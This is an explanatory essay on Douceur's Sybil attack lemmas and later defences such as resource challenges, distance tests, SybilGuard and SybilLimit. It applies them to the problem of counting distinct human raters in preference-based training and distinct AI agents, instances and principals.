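# Douceur's Sybil result and the problem of counting AI agents and human raters

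## Identities, participants and why systems count them

In a Sybil attack, one participant uses several identities to gain influence over a system that counts identities. Online polls, file-sharing networks and the rating schemes that help train AI models are all vulnerable, because the people who run them see accounts and can only guess who or what is behind each one.

Suppose five accounts vote on which of two chatbot answers is better, and answer A wins by three votes to two. If one person owns all three accounts that chose A, then only three people voted, and two of them preferred B. Nobody tampered with the count, but A won because each account was treated as a separate person.

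The standard vocabulary comes from John Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002). An entity is an actual participant, whether a person, an organisation, a machine or a running AI agent. An identity is the lasting label (an account, a cryptographic key, a name) under which an entity appears to others. A Sybil identity is any identity an entity presents beyond its first. The vote above had three entities and five identities, two of them Sybil. Extra identities matter when a system gives something to each identity, such as a vote. They do no harm by themselves, and many people keep separate accounts for work and private life.

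Cryptography is of limited help in counting participants. Douceur points out that most earlier research on electronic identity dealt with persistence and unforgeability, not distinctness. If someone signs every message with the same secret key, readers can be confident that today's message and last week's have the same author and that no outsider forged either. But anyone can generate a thousand keys, and readers can't tell from two keys alone whether they belong to one holder or two.

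Brian Zill suggested the name "Sybil" to Douceur. It refers to Flora Rheta Schreiber's *Sybil* (1973), a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. The earlier word was "pseudospoofing". *Accountability*, a chapter by Dingledine, Freedman and Molnar in a 2001 book on peer-to-peer systems, credits that word to L. Detweiler, a subscriber to the Cypherpunks mailing list.

### What separate participants are good for

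Douceur wrote about peer-to-peer systems, networks in which computers store files or do work for one another. Their designers rely on having many separate participants, partly to protect against data loss. Suppose three machines each store a copy of a file, and each has a one in ten chance of losing its data in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing all three copies that year is one in a thousand. If the three participants are one machine using three identities, the chance is one in ten, and the machine's owner can also delete the file on purpose.

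Splitting a task protects privacy in a similar way. An anonymous mail system can pass each message through several relays so that no single relay knows both the sender and the recipient. This works as long as different parties run the relays. If one party runs all of them under different names, it can match senders with recipients, and users see no sign of it.

With raters, the benefit is that individual errors tend to average out. Take five raters who each pick the better of two answers 70% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated. Their majority is right about 84% of the time. Now let one person control three of the five accounts and vote the same way with each. The majority is right exactly as often as that person is, 70%, and the other two raters cannot change any result. (The assumption about unrelated mistakes is doing a lot of work in this example, and five different people may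 not satisfy it either.)

Other systems give each participant a share. Dingledine and colleagues mention web polls, where someone can register and vote 10, 15 or 1,500 times, and free web hosts, where a user can get extra space by registering under six or seven names. They worry most about reputation systems, where a trader with a bad record can return under a new name and use many other accounts to praise it.

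All of these uses fail for the same reason. The designer wanted several entities and got several identities.

### How anyone could know

People were arguing about duplicate identities well before Douceur's paper. Detweiler (1993), in *on the CYPHERPUNKS, PSEUDOSPOOFING, and POISON*, asked how subscribers to a mailing list could be sure that each address belonged to a different person, and described how a few subscribers could create the illusion of a consensus. Detweiler proposed that each subscriber have at most one anonymous identity and at most one "real" one. The replies, which Detweiler reproduced, were unfriendly. Eric Hughes answered that "that which can never be enforced should not be prohibited", because anyone who wanted several cryptographically protected pseudonyms could have them. Timothy May worried that enforcement might lead to state-run registries of persons, and preferred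 to tolerate the occasional trouble that pseudonyms cause.

Douceur's paper bears on Hughes's claim about what is possible, rather than May's about what is worth the drawbacks. It starts from the only three sources of information that an entity has about a stranger: a trusted agency, the entity itself, and other entities that it has no special reason to trust.

An entity can test for itself whether two identities are distinct by setting a task that two separate machines could do but one machine pretending to be two could not. It can also rely on others, accepting a new identity when enough already accepted identities vouch for it. Douceur proved limits on both methods and concluded that, in a large system, neither can establish that identities are distinct under realistic conditions.

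That leaves the trusted agency, or certifier, which others trust to ensure that each entity gets only one identity. It need not tell anyone who the entity is. A certifier can be explicit, like a company that issues digital certificates, but Douceur points out that people also rely on certifiers without noticing. A storage system called CFS, for example, labelled each computer partly by its internet address. A central body, ICANN, oversaw how addresses were allocated, so CFS was in effect using ICANN as its certifier. A system can lose such a certifier without any decision by the people who run it. Internet engineers had proposed a change to addressing that would remove much of the central allocation CFS assumed, but the proposal was meant to protect users' privacy and had no apparent connection with CFS.

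### How human feedback trains a model

Training AI models is one place where a head count now matters. A language model first learns from a very large body of text to predict how a passage continues. That alone does not make it a good assistant. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so developers use people's judgements instead, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the procedure that OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

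The developer starts with a model that has already learned to answer questions and generates two or more answers to the same prompt. A rater, someone who judges or compares model outputs for pay or as a volunteer, picks the best one. Raters compare answers because this is often easier and more reliable than scoring a single answer, according to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning. The developer collects comparisons across many prompts and raters. The feedback pool is the set of rater identities behind these comparisons.

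Next, the developer fits a reward model to the comparisons. This second model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a numerical score. In the last step, the original model produces new answers, the reward model scores them in place of the raters, and a training algorithm adjusts the original model to make high-scoring answers more likely.

To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually use the Bradley-Terry model. Write s(A) and s(B) for the scores of two answers. Then

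P(A is preferred to B) = σ(s(A) − s(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so adding the same amount to every score does not change the probabilities. The developer fits the reward model by choosing the parameters that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. In practice, this means minimising the average of −log σ(s(chosen) − s(rejected)) over all the comparisons.

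That average has one term per comparison, regardless of who made it. In the vote at the beginning, A won three of the five comparisons. If the reward model can fit those comparisons exactly, then σ(s(A) − s(B)) = 3/5, which puts A ahead by about 0.41. If each person is counted once instead, A has one supporter out of three and is behind by about 0.69. The choice between counting comparisons and counting people therefore determines whether a model trained on the scores learns to write more like A or more like B.

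The usual mathematical description of the process also obscures how many humans took part, because it includes only one. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe a single human whose judgements carry some random noise, and they warn that this framework departs from reality in several ways.

Human feedback probably matters somewhat less than it did in 2023, because other kinds of training have grown. Lambert describes it as one part of a longer process. Where a computer can check the answer, as in much of mathematics, developers can reward correctness directly. AI models also now supply many of the comparisons that people used to make. Still, Lambert reports that the leading laboratories treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. Developers typically buy it from vendors, who deliver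 it in weekly batches, and a contract of about $500,000 counts as small. In a passage reproduced by the policy-tracking site ConductAtlas, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes the company's partnerships with data work platforms, whose workers help to improve its models through preference selection and safety evaluation. Volunteers matter too, mostly for ranking models. On the Arena platform, users compare answers from anonymous models head to head. Lambert lists "who is completing the data?" among the field's open questions.

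### Models, instances, accounts and principals

The counting problem also arises with the growing population of AI agents. An AI agent is a system built around a model that can take actions, such as searching the web, sending email or running code, as well as answer questions. It can work through many steps of a task with little human direction.

In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) published an email whose sender claimed to be an autonomous instance of Anthropic's Claude, with no person operating it. The sender said it had a server, a cryptocurrency wallet holding $4.75, and 24 hours to bring the wallet to $10. It said its rules included not borrowing the operator's identity and never claiming to be human to someone who sincerely asked.

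If the email is true, it involves four things that are easy to confuse. The model is Claude, the trained system, which can serve many users at once. The instance is one running copy of an agent, with its own task and memory, here the copy that has to fill the wallet. The accounts are the labels by which others know the instance, here the wallet and an address on a mail server that it set up. The principal is the person or organisation the agent acts for, here the operator who supplied the money and the rules. Schneier's readers can see only the account, so they cannot rule out that the same operator started forty instances with forty addresses, or that a person wrote the whole email.

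Principals, models, instances and accounts do not correspond one to one. A company that runs three instances of a single model and gives each of them two email addresses is one principal with one model, three instances and six accounts. Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) note in *IDs for AI Systems* that one product can run on several models, so its name does not identify the model in use. They also note that ordinary user accounts distinguish users but not the instances a single user runs, and that an instance can create further instances. The boundary of an instance also has to be defined. Chan and colleagues treat an instance as roughly one chat session, and under their definition asking a chatbot to regenerate its answer creates a new one.

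It is usually obvious what to count when counting people, but anyone counting agents has to choose a unit, and the right choice depends on what the count is for. A poll about what customers want should probably count principals, since twenty agents working for one customer represent one customer's wishes. Someone who spreads a job over several agents so that a single crash cannot ruin it needs to count instances. The law has not settled how to count agents. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine an agent that spawns seventeen copies of itself and ask whether that makes one agent or eighteen.

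Even after someone has made that choice, the operator of a rating platform or a marketplace for agents is in roughly the same position as Detweiler in 1993, looking at a list of addresses. When can the operator find out how many participants the system has, and from whom?

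## Testing strangers directly: Douceur's model and his first two lemmas

An operator with nobody to ask about the accounts on the list can only send them messages and study the replies. Douceur built a formal model of this situation to prove what such an operator can learn.

The model consists of a set of entities and a communication cloud. Each entity has one pipe into the cloud, and its messages reach all the others within a bounded time, though not everyone receives messages in the same order. Correct entities follow the designer's protocol and present one identity each. Faulty entities can do anything their resources allow, including presenting as many identities as they like. (The terms "correct" and "faulty" come from research on fault tolerance, and Douceur admits that "honest" and "deceptive" might fit better.) One correct entity, the local entity, has to decide which identities to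 accept.

Public-key cryptography works in this model because no entity has enough computing power to break it. A newcomer generates a key pair and uses a short digest of the public key as its identity, which no outsider can forge. Two entities that have acknowledged each other can exchange private messages through the shared cloud.

Douceur's model is much more favorable to the defender than the internet is. In the model, an attacker can't block messages, cut anyone off or take over someone else's identity. Douceur chose these assumptions because they strengthen a negative result. If an attacker can present extra identities under these conditions, the same attack also works on a network that loses messages, unless that network gives the defender a new source of information.

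Douceur left out direct physical links between entities. If a technician runs ten cables from a server to ten machines, the server can tell that messages on cable 3 and cable 7 come from different machines, but only because the technician didn't plug both cables into the same one. The technician has acted as a certifier, and Douceur wanted to know what the local entity could find out without one.

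### Three resource challenges

A resource challenge is a task too demanding for one machine to do twice in the time allowed. Douceur describes one for each of three resources.

To test communication capacity, the local entity broadcasts a request for identities and accepts only replies that arrive within a set time. A participant whose connection can carry only one reply in that time can't answer under two names.

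To test storage, the local entity sends each identity a large amount of data to keep. The data is different for each identity, so one copy can't be used for two, and it is incompressible, so it can't be stored in less space. The local entity keeps short excerpts and later asks for them. Someone who has discarded half of the data has a 50% chance of failing each request and about a one in a million chance of passing twenty.

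For computation, the local entity sets a puzzle based on a hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. The local entity picks a large random number y and sends it as the challenge:

given y, find x and z such that the last n bits of hash(x | y | z) are all zero

The bars mean that x, y and z are joined end to end. With a good hash function, nobody knows a better method than trying one x and z after another. Each attempt succeeds with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the average number of attempts is 2ⁿ. For n = 20 that is 1,048,576, or about a million hashes to find a solution, while checking it takes a single hash. Each additional bit doubles the work. Because y is random and new, nobody can start early. (The freedom to choose both x and z only matters when several challengers test the same identity at once.)

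How long this takes depends on the hardware. Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Identity Creation*, measured 6.1 million hashes per second on one core of an ordinary processor, which would solve the n = 20 puzzle in about a sixth of a second on average. Solving time also depends heavily on luck. If the deadline equals the average, about 37% of honest participants will miss it. *Resource-Competitive Sybil Defenses* (2019) describes asking for many solutions to an easier puzzle instead, so that good and bad luck mostly even out. With 100 solutions, the typical variation in total work falls from about 100% of the average to about 10%.

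### Lemma 1: stronger participants can hold more identities

The resource ratio ρ is the attacker's resources divided by those of the weakest participant the system must admit. Douceur's first lemma is that the attacker can present ⌊ρ⌋ distinct identities (ρ rounded down to a whole number).

To prove this, let r be the weakest participant's resources and let g = ⌊ρ⌋. The system has to admit g separate participants with resources r each, so g × r must be enough to gain g identities. The attacker has ρ × r, which is at least that much, so it can do everything those g participants would have done.

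The proof applies to any test of the resource in question, so a cleverer puzzle doesn't help. A harder puzzle doesn't help either, because the weakest participant must still be able to solve it.

Suppose a system has 1,000 honest participants, all with the minimum resources, and one attacker with ρ = 64. The attacker can hold 64 of the 1,064 identities, or 6%. Ten such attackers can hold 640 of 1,640, or 39%. Giving the honest participants more resources doesn't reduce the attackers' share of identities, because each honest participant still presents only one. If all 1,000 had ten times the minimum, one attacker would have about 0.6% of the total resources and could still hold 6% of the identities.

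A ratio of 64 is now far too low for hash puzzles. Maleki and colleagues estimate that a high-end graphics card computes hashes about 3,500 times as fast as one processor core, and that a specialised chip for mining cryptocurrency is about 65 million times as fast. Against 10,000 honest participants with one core each, an attacker could hold 26% of the identities with one graphics card, 78% with ten, and well over 99% with one mining chip. Günther and Pietrzak (2025) similarly conclude that puzzles have to be easy in peer-to-peer networks that don't require much computing power of their members, so even moderately powerful hardware can sustain many Sybil identities.

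So far ⌊ρ⌋ is only the number of identities that the attacker can certainly get. Douceur's three challenges can in theory make it the maximum as well. Each challenge has to occupy the weakest participant's full capacity until the deadline. Each identity needs a different challenge, so that one piece of work can't count twice, and all identities need the same deadline. An attacker with 64 times that capacity can then complete at most 64 challenges. *ToGCom* (2020), which describes a puzzle-based defence, uses the same idea when it assumes that an attacker with a fraction α of the computing power can solve a fraction α of the puzzles if every identity is solving puzzles in the same round.

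Maleki and colleagues prove a version of this upper bound. If N honest participants are active and the attacker runs P processors, each able to finish m tests before the deadline, then the attacker's share of the active identities is at most Pm/(N + Pm), however many keys the attacker has registered. The proof requires fresh challenges, separate work for each identity and a shared deadline. Maleki and colleagues identify the shared deadline with Douceur's requirement that tests be simultaneous.

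### Lemma 2: testing in turn removes the limit

Douceur's second lemma shows why the shared deadline matters. If the local entity accepts identities that it did not test simultaneously, a single faulty entity can present any number of them. In the proof, the faulty entity presents one identity and passes its test. Its resources are then free again, so it uses them to pass the test for a second identity, then a third, and so on.

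If one-second tests are run one after another, a machine with the minimum resources can collect 86,400 identities in a day. Its resource ratio is 1, so simultaneous tests would have limited it to one identity. This is awkward for designers because people join a system at different times, and the obvious time to test them is on arrival.

One fix is to make identities expire unless their owners keep passing tests. Li, Mittal and colleagues (2012), in *SybilControl*, designed a network whose members regularly send each other new challenges and refuse to deal with anyone who hasn't recently solved a puzzle. A user's computing power then limits how many identities the user can keep. The slowest user is again the constraint, since the interval between puzzles must be long enough for that user to solve one.

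Retesting limits the number of identities an attacker can keep, but the limit can still be high. Suppose each identity has to pass a one-second test every hour, at its own time. A minimal machine can pass the tests for 3,600 identities each hour and then start again. In general, the attacker can keep about ρ × (interval ÷ length of test) identities. To bring this down to ρ, the designer must either test everyone continuously or test everyone at the same time. Maleki and colleagues similarly report that, with hourly tests that take a few seconds, one processor can support several hundred times as many identities when their deadlines differ as when they share one.

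Wei Dai (2002) also replied within months of Douceur's paper, in *Re: weak secure IDs*, a message to a mailing list on distributed storage. He argued that simultaneous tests are unnecessary if the work an attacker must do to generate each new identity grows exponentially. This works because the attacker in Douceur's proof can reuse the same resources for each new identity with no increase in work. If each identity took twice as long as the previous one, starting from one second, a machine would gain 16 on the first day instead of the 86,400 it would gain at one second each. Dai conceded that Douceur's point about unequal resources still applied, since an attacker could drive up the requirements until slow machines could no longer take part, and called this "an acceptable loss".

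Storage is a partial exception to Lemma 2. Computing speed and bandwidth become available again as soon as a test ends, but stored data takes up space for as long as the holder might have to produce it. The local entity can therefore extend the test indefinitely by occasionally asking for new excerpts. An attacker who fills a disk with one identity's data has to delete some of it to make room for a second identity, and will eventually fail to produce an excerpt of the first identity's data. The local entity may accept a Sybil identity at first, but will drop it once it fails a request.

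A storage test has to use most of each participant's disk, which leaves little space for other work. If the weakest participant has 100 gigabytes and the test takes up only 10, an attacker with the same disk can hold ten identities. Douceur suggests storing data that somebody wants. The local entity would compress it and encrypt it with a different key for each participant, which makes every copy unique and incompressible. Günther and Pietrzak propose something related for storage networks, whose members contribute a lot of disk space anyway. Members would set aside part of that space to prove that they have it, and an attacker would have to supply a fixed share of all the contributed space to control a fixed share of the network.

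### What Douceur proved and what he claimed

Under the first lemma, an attacker can present extra identities when ρ is at least 2, and under the second, when the tests are not simultaneous. If everyone has less than twice the resources of the weakest participant and takes a suitable test at the same time, neither lemma shows that an attacker can present an extra identity.

Douceur claims that these conditions are "neither justifiable as assumptions nor practically realizable as system requirements" in a large-scale distributed system. He gives reasons but no proof. For example, he argues that large systems are inevitably made up of unequal machines, and that testing everybody at once gets harder as a system grows. The claim is a judgement about computers and networks, so new technology could in principle overturn it.

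His judgement about unequal resources still holds. The gap in hashing speed is now enormous, partly because hashing is easy to divide among many circuits running in parallel. Maleki and colleagues try to narrow it with a verifiable delay function, a calculation whose steps have to run one after another but whose result others can check quickly. On this task the fastest known processor is only 2 to 8 times as fast as an ordinary or slow one, and they allow for a factor of 28 in case someone builds a specialised chip. But even if all processors ran at the same speed, some people could afford to buy or rent many more of them than others. With a speed advantage of 7, against 10,000 honest participants, an attacker with 100 cores could hold up to 6.5% of the identities, and one with 1,000 cores could hold up to 41%.

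System-wide coordination looks more feasible than it did in 2002. In the scheme of Maleki and colleagues, a public service publishes an unpredictable number at the start of each period, every participant computes on it, and a public log records which results arrive before the deadline. In a trial with 16 honest identities, each with one processor core, the verifier accepted all 320 results over 20 periods. The trial was far smaller than a global network, and participants have to trust the log not to backdate entries. But the log requires much less trust than a certifier, because its operator doesn't need to know who anyone is.

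The conditions are easier to meet in small systems. Mónica, Leitão and colleagues (2009) studied wireless networks where all devices are within direct range of each other. They combined several resource tests to detect and exclude Sybil identities. Their algorithm gives each correct device a group of identities to consult, and most of the identities that the different groups have in common are correct, with a probability that the designer can set as close to 1 as they like.

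Later accounts of Douceur's paper often fail to distinguish what he proved from what he claimed. Levine, Shields and Margolin write in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* that he "has proven the ineffectiveness" of resource tests, although they add in the same paragraph that such tests do in theory limit the number of identities. In *Scarcity Is Not Enough*, Maleki, Sainz and colleagues (2026) credit Douceur with establishing that nobody can prevent identity replication in an open system without a trusted authority, but they leave out his exceptions. It would be more accurate to say that resource tests can limit Sybil identities, but that the limit rises with the inequality between participants and disappears if the system tests newcomers one at a time and never retests them.

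Whether a limit is good enough depends on the use. In simulations of their network, Li and colleagues found that more than 99% of lookups could still succeed when the attacker controlled 20% of the computing power. But Levine and colleagues point out that two identities are enough to attack anonymity in Tor, a network of anonymising relays, so even ρ = 2 is too high for Tor.

### Using distance instead of resources

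In *On the Establishment of Distinct Identities in Overlay Networks*, Bazzi and Konjevod try to escape the result by questioning Douceur's model. They observe that his assumptions eliminate location, which participants in real networks have. A message takes time to travel, so a participant can seem farther away than it is by delaying its replies, but it can't seem closer. Each probe contains a random string that the reply must repeat, so no one can answer before the probe arrives.

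Their simplest example uses two honest computers, A and B, as beacons that measure how long replies take. Suppose messages take 40 milliseconds to travel from A to B, and the system's only attacker is 10 milliseconds from A. The attacker must then be at least 30 milliseconds from B, because otherwise the route from A to B through the attacker would be shorter than the direct one. The attacker can invent a million identities that can all show they are within 20 milliseconds of A, but none of them can show this for B, however much computing power the attacker has.

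Suppose a system asks n identities near A and n identities near B to store a file. The attacker's identities can only be in the group near A, so the group near B consists of n different honest participants. Someone who doesn't know where the attacker is can't tell which group is honest, but can be sure that at least n separate participants have the file. Bazzi and Konjevod call this a group-distinctness test. It gives a minimum for the number of entities behind a set of identities, which is often all a designer needs.

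This doesn't refute Lemma 1 or Lemma 2, because replying quickly from two distant places is one more task that two entities can do and one cannot. Location therefore works as a fourth resource, measured by how many places an attacker can occupy. In one of their protocols, three beacons surround an area on a flat map, and two colluding machines can't invent a participant at a third point inside it, though three can if there is one near each beacon. Another protocol uses messages whose range the recipients can't determine. With three honest beacons, it limits k colluding machines to appearing in at most k² places, which is still a hundred for ten machines. These limits are probably more useful for sensors scattered across a field than for the internet, where one person can rent servers in many cities.

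The method also needs travel times to behave like distances. They must be about the same in both directions, and a detour must never be faster than the direct route. Bazzi and Konjevod expect this to be roughly true on the internet when traffic is light, if the beacons repeat their measurements and keep the shortest times, but they say the question needs more study. They also assume that participants don't move, and they have no fully satisfactory answer to attackers who forward and delay other people's messages. The test can also miss honest participants, because machines on the same local network appear to be in the same place. Twenty people in one office may look like one person with twenty accounts.

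Finally, somebody has to choose beacons that are distinct from one another, and enough of them must be honest. Some of the two-dimensional protocols need at least 3 + 2f beacons, suitably arranged around the participant, to tolerate f corrupt ones. Bazzi and Konjevod suggest that a central authority could certify the first beacons, or that a participant could test them with Douceur's resource challenges, which is much easier for a handful of beacons than for a whole network.

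## Letting accepted identities vouch for new ones

Testing every stranger yourself is slow, so people often rely on introductions. In the web of trust around PGP, an email encryption program, users sign the keys of people they know, and anyone can choose to accept a stranger's key if enough people they trust have signed it. Douceur considers whether a computer system could count participants in a similar way. The local entity would test some identities itself, then accept any newcomer if q identities it has already accepted vouch for it. An identity vouches for a newcomer by claiming to have accepted it.

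Dishonest vouchers can break this rule, and so can an attacker who deals only with honest ones.

### Lemma 3: enough attackers can vouch for anyone

Suppose a system accepts any new identity that q accepted identities vouch for. By Douceur's third lemma, a group F of attackers working together can then get any number of identities accepted if |F| is at least q, or if their combined resources at least equal those of q + |F| minimally capable participants.

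If there are q attackers, each passes the test once, as an honest participant would. They then hold q accepted identities, which can vouch for any number of invented ones.

A smaller group needs stronger machines. By Lemma 1, an attacker with r times the minimum resources can hold ⌊r⌋ identities. Rounding down costs each attacker less than one unit, so

⌊r₁⌋ + ⌊r₂⌋ + … > (r₁ + r₂ + …) − |F| ≥ q

The group again holds at least q identities and can vouch for the rest.

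With q = 3, a single attacker meets Douceur's condition with four units of resources. The condition is slightly stricter than necessary, because Lemma 1 already gives an attacker with three units three identities. An attacker with two units can hold only two identities, but a third unit gives it enough identities to vouch for as many more as it wants.

Raising q only helps for a while, because Douceur expects the number of faulty participants to grow with the system. If 1% of participants are cooperating attackers, q = 10 fails at 1,000 participants and q = 100 fails at 10,000. A high q also burdens honest newcomers, who have to satisfy that many vouchers before anyone else will deal with them.

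### Lemma 4: honest vouchers who test at different times

The fourth lemma shows that even a single attacker with minimal resources can gain ⌊|C|/q⌋ identities if the |C| honest participants test newcomers at different times.

To prove this, divide the honest participants into groups of at least q. The attacker presents one identity to the first group and passes its tests. Its resources are then free, so it presents a second identity to the second group, and so on. At least q honest participants end up vouching for each identity, and they are correct that it passed their tests.

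With 1,000 honest participants and q = 10, the attacker gains 100 identities. Douceur concludes that a system able to tolerate a fraction φ of faulty identities can tolerate only a fraction φ/g of faulty entities, where g is the number of identities per attacker. A system that tolerates a third of its identities being faulty would therefore tolerate one faulty entity in 300. This slightly understates the tolerance, because five attackers would hold 500 of 1,500 identities, exactly a third, while making up about one entity in 200. Douceur adds that this reduced tolerance may be acceptable for some systems.

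This is acceptable only if the attacker stops at 100 identities. A newcomer needs just ten accepted identities to vouch for it, so under the same rule the attacker's 100 can vouch for others without limit, as in Lemma 3. The local entity could prevent this by letting only identities it has tested itself vouch for new ones.

### Answering many challengers at once

Honest participants could prevent the attack in Lemma 4 by all testing newcomers at the same time, but then every newcomer, including the weakest honest machine, would have to pass all of their challenges at once.

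Whether a newcomer can answer several challengers at once depends on the resource being tested. In Douceur's model, a single broadcast reply reaches every challenger, although he admits that this is less practical on real networks. A newcomer can also answer computing challenges together by combining the puzzles. Storage probably doesn't work, because data kept for one challenger takes up space needed for another's.

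In Douceur's hash puzzle, the newcomer looks for values x and z to put before and after the challenger's random number y. A newcomer that receives m challenges can instead look for a single value w such that

the last n bits of hash(0 | y₁ | y₂ | … | yₘ | w) are all zero

This takes about as many attempts as one ordinary puzzle. Each challenger uses the part of the string before its own number as x and the part after it as z. With three challengers, the second receives x = 0 | y₁ and z = y₃ | w. The string contains the second challenger's own random number, y₂, so that challenger knows the newcomer did the work after receiving the challenge.

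An attacker could try the same trick with two identities, combining the two puzzles that one challenger has sent them. The challenger can catch this by comparing the complete strings, since two identities that submit the same string must have shared the work. But an attacker who shows one identity to challenger A and another to challenger B could still answer both with one string, unless A and B compare the strings they received.

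### SybilGuard: counting links instead of vouchers

Lemma 3 holds because a voucher from an invented identity counts as much as one from a real participant. In the mid-2000s, researchers turned to friendships because attackers couldn't multiply them as easily as identities.

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) uses a graph in which each node is an identity. A link joins two identities if their owners have a strong relationship, for example as relatives or colleagues, and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. The owners agree on a secret key outside the system, perhaps by phone. Honest users make up one region of the graph and the attacker's identities make up another. Each link between the regions, called an attack edge, exists because the attacker has persuaded an honest person to trust them. An attacker can invent any number of identities and link them to one another,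 but this adds no attack edges.

Douceur's model contains no links of this kind, so his lemmas don't rule the method out.

If only a few attack edges connect many Sybil identities to the honest region, the graph has a bottleneck. Finding it directly would require mapping the whole network and solving a computationally hard problem. Yu and colleagues instead use random walks, in which a message passes from friend to friend. A walk that starts in the honest region and isn't too long will probably stay there, because few edges lead out. Walks spread out quickly within the honest region if the network is fast mixing. This means that after a number of steps proportional to log n, where n is the number of users, a walk's position barely depends on where it began.

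The protocol has three steps:

1. Each user randomly pairs incoming links with outgoing links and keeps the pairing fixed. A message that arrives from one friend always leaves towards the same other friend. If two routes ever cross the same link in the same direction, they therefore stay together from then on.
2. Each user sends messages along routes of a fixed length, about 2,000 steps in a network of a million users, and registers a public key with the users on the way.
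3. A user who wants to check a newcomer (the verifier) accepts the newcomer if their routes meet often enough.

Two honest users' routes usually meet for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. If each route visited 2,000 people drawn at random from a million, the two routes would have four people in common on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 98%.

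A Sybil identity's route must cross an attack edge to meet the verifier's route in the honest region. All routes that cross the same attack edge then merge, and differ only in how many steps they have left. That number has at most 2,000 possible values, and each allows one key, so the verifier accepts at most about 2,000 Sybil identities per attack edge, however many the attacker has invented.

Even with this limit, 500 attack edges could let Sybil identities outnumber a million honest users. Above about 15,000 attack edges there is no limit, because the verifier's own long routes are too likely to enter the Sybil region.

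### SybilLimit: many short routes

*SybilLimit*, by Yu, Gibbons and colleagues, reduces the number of accepted Sybil identities to about ten per attack edge. It replaces the long routes with many short ones, each about log n steps long, and compares only the last link of each route, called its tail. A newcomer registers a key at each of its tails. The verifier accepts the newcomer if that key is registered at one of the verifier's own tails.

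A short calculation shows why this helps. Suppose there are m friendships in the honest region. Each can be crossed in two directions, so there are 2m possible tails. Every user runs r routes of length w, with a fresh set of random pairings for each. Through one attack edge, the attacker can reach at most w tails per set of pairings, or rw in total. Each of the verifier's r tails matches any given one of these with probability 1/(2m), so the expected number of matches is

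rw × r / (2m) = w × r² / (2m)

Yu and colleagues make r proportional to √m, so r²/m is constant. The number of matches therefore grows only with w, which is proportional to the logarithm of the network's size.

With so many routes, though, some of the verifier's own will probably enter the Sybil region, where the attacker can choose their tails. To limit how many identities can get in through a compromised tail, the verifier counts the newcomers assigned to each tail. It assigns each newcomer to the matching tail with the lowest count, and rejects the newcomer if this would push the count far above the average.

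In a synthetic network of a million users, an attacker would need nearly 100,000 attack edges to outnumber the honest users, compared with 500 under SybilGuard. Yu and colleagues also prove that no protocol relying on mixing time can push the number of accepted Sybil identities per attack edge towards zero, so an attacker always gains something by fooling an honest person. The guarantees don't cover a small fraction of honest verifiers, usually those close to an attack edge.

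### Do real social networks fit the assumptions?

The proofs assume that honest users form a fast-mixing network, which was a controversial assumption when Yu and colleagues published SybilGuard. They later tested the assumption on data from Friendster, LiveJournal and DBLP, a database of computer science publications. The largest network had nearly a million nodes. They found that random walks of 10 to 20 steps mixed well, despite the visible communities in the data.

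In 2010, Viswanath, Post and colleagues compared several of these schemes in *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses*. They found that, despite very different algorithms, all of the schemes work by detecting the community around a trusted node. This is a problem when honest users form several tight communities. Suppose five friendships connect two university departments, and five attack edges connect one of the departments to a group of Sybil identities. From inside that department, the other department and the Sybil group may look much the same. They concluded that networks with well-defined communities are more vulnerable, and that attackers can be even more effective if they choose carefully where to place their links.

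Alvisi, Clement and Panconesi (2013), in *Sok*, made more constructive use of the connection with community detection. They traced how Sybil defences relate to the theory of random walks, and used that relationship to identify a community detection algorithm with provable guarantees.

A better algorithm doesn't help if attack edges are plentiful. Yang and colleagues reported in 2014 that fake accounts on Renren, a Chinese social network, tended to have few links to one another and many to real users. That pattern has no bottleneck, so limiting the number of fake identities accepted per attack edge helps little. SybilGuard requires much stronger trust than accepting a friend request, but the evidence for fast mixing came partly from sites like Friendster and LiveJournal, where links are easier to get. It isn't clear that a network can make links hard enough for attackers to get while still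 having enough links among honest users for fast mixing.

### Somebody has to choose where to start

The shape of the graph alone doesn't show which side is honest. To a verifier inside the Sybil region, the honest users would look like the suspicious group behind the bottleneck. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their method works partly because the verifier is honest, "which breaks symmetry".

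This assumption is easy to meet for someone choosing where to store backup files, since they can start from themselves and their friends. It is more of a problem for an operator who needs one list for everybody. In SybilGuard, two honest verifiers can accept slightly different sets of users, so there is no official count. A rating platform operator who wants one has to choose a starting point, usually called a seed, on everyone's behalf, which makes them a certifier on a small scale. Checking a few dozen seeds is much easier than checking a million users, but a community with few links to the seeds may be left out, and a dishonest seed can bring in a large group of Sybil identities.

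### AgentValve: limiting losses instead of identities

AI agents don't have relatives or colleagues, so designers of their trust graphs use records of payments and calls instead. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, October 2026) considers open markets where agents choose and pay service providers without human review. Ratings are a poor guide in these markets. The paper cites a study that flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers in three agent registries as possible members of coordinated campaigns.

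AgentValve limits how much money honest agents can lose to all Sybil identities combined, without trying to work out which identities are Sybil. *Exploring the design space of social network-based Sybil defenses* (Viswanath, Mondal and colleagues, 2012) calls this approach Sybil tolerance, as opposed to Sybil detection.

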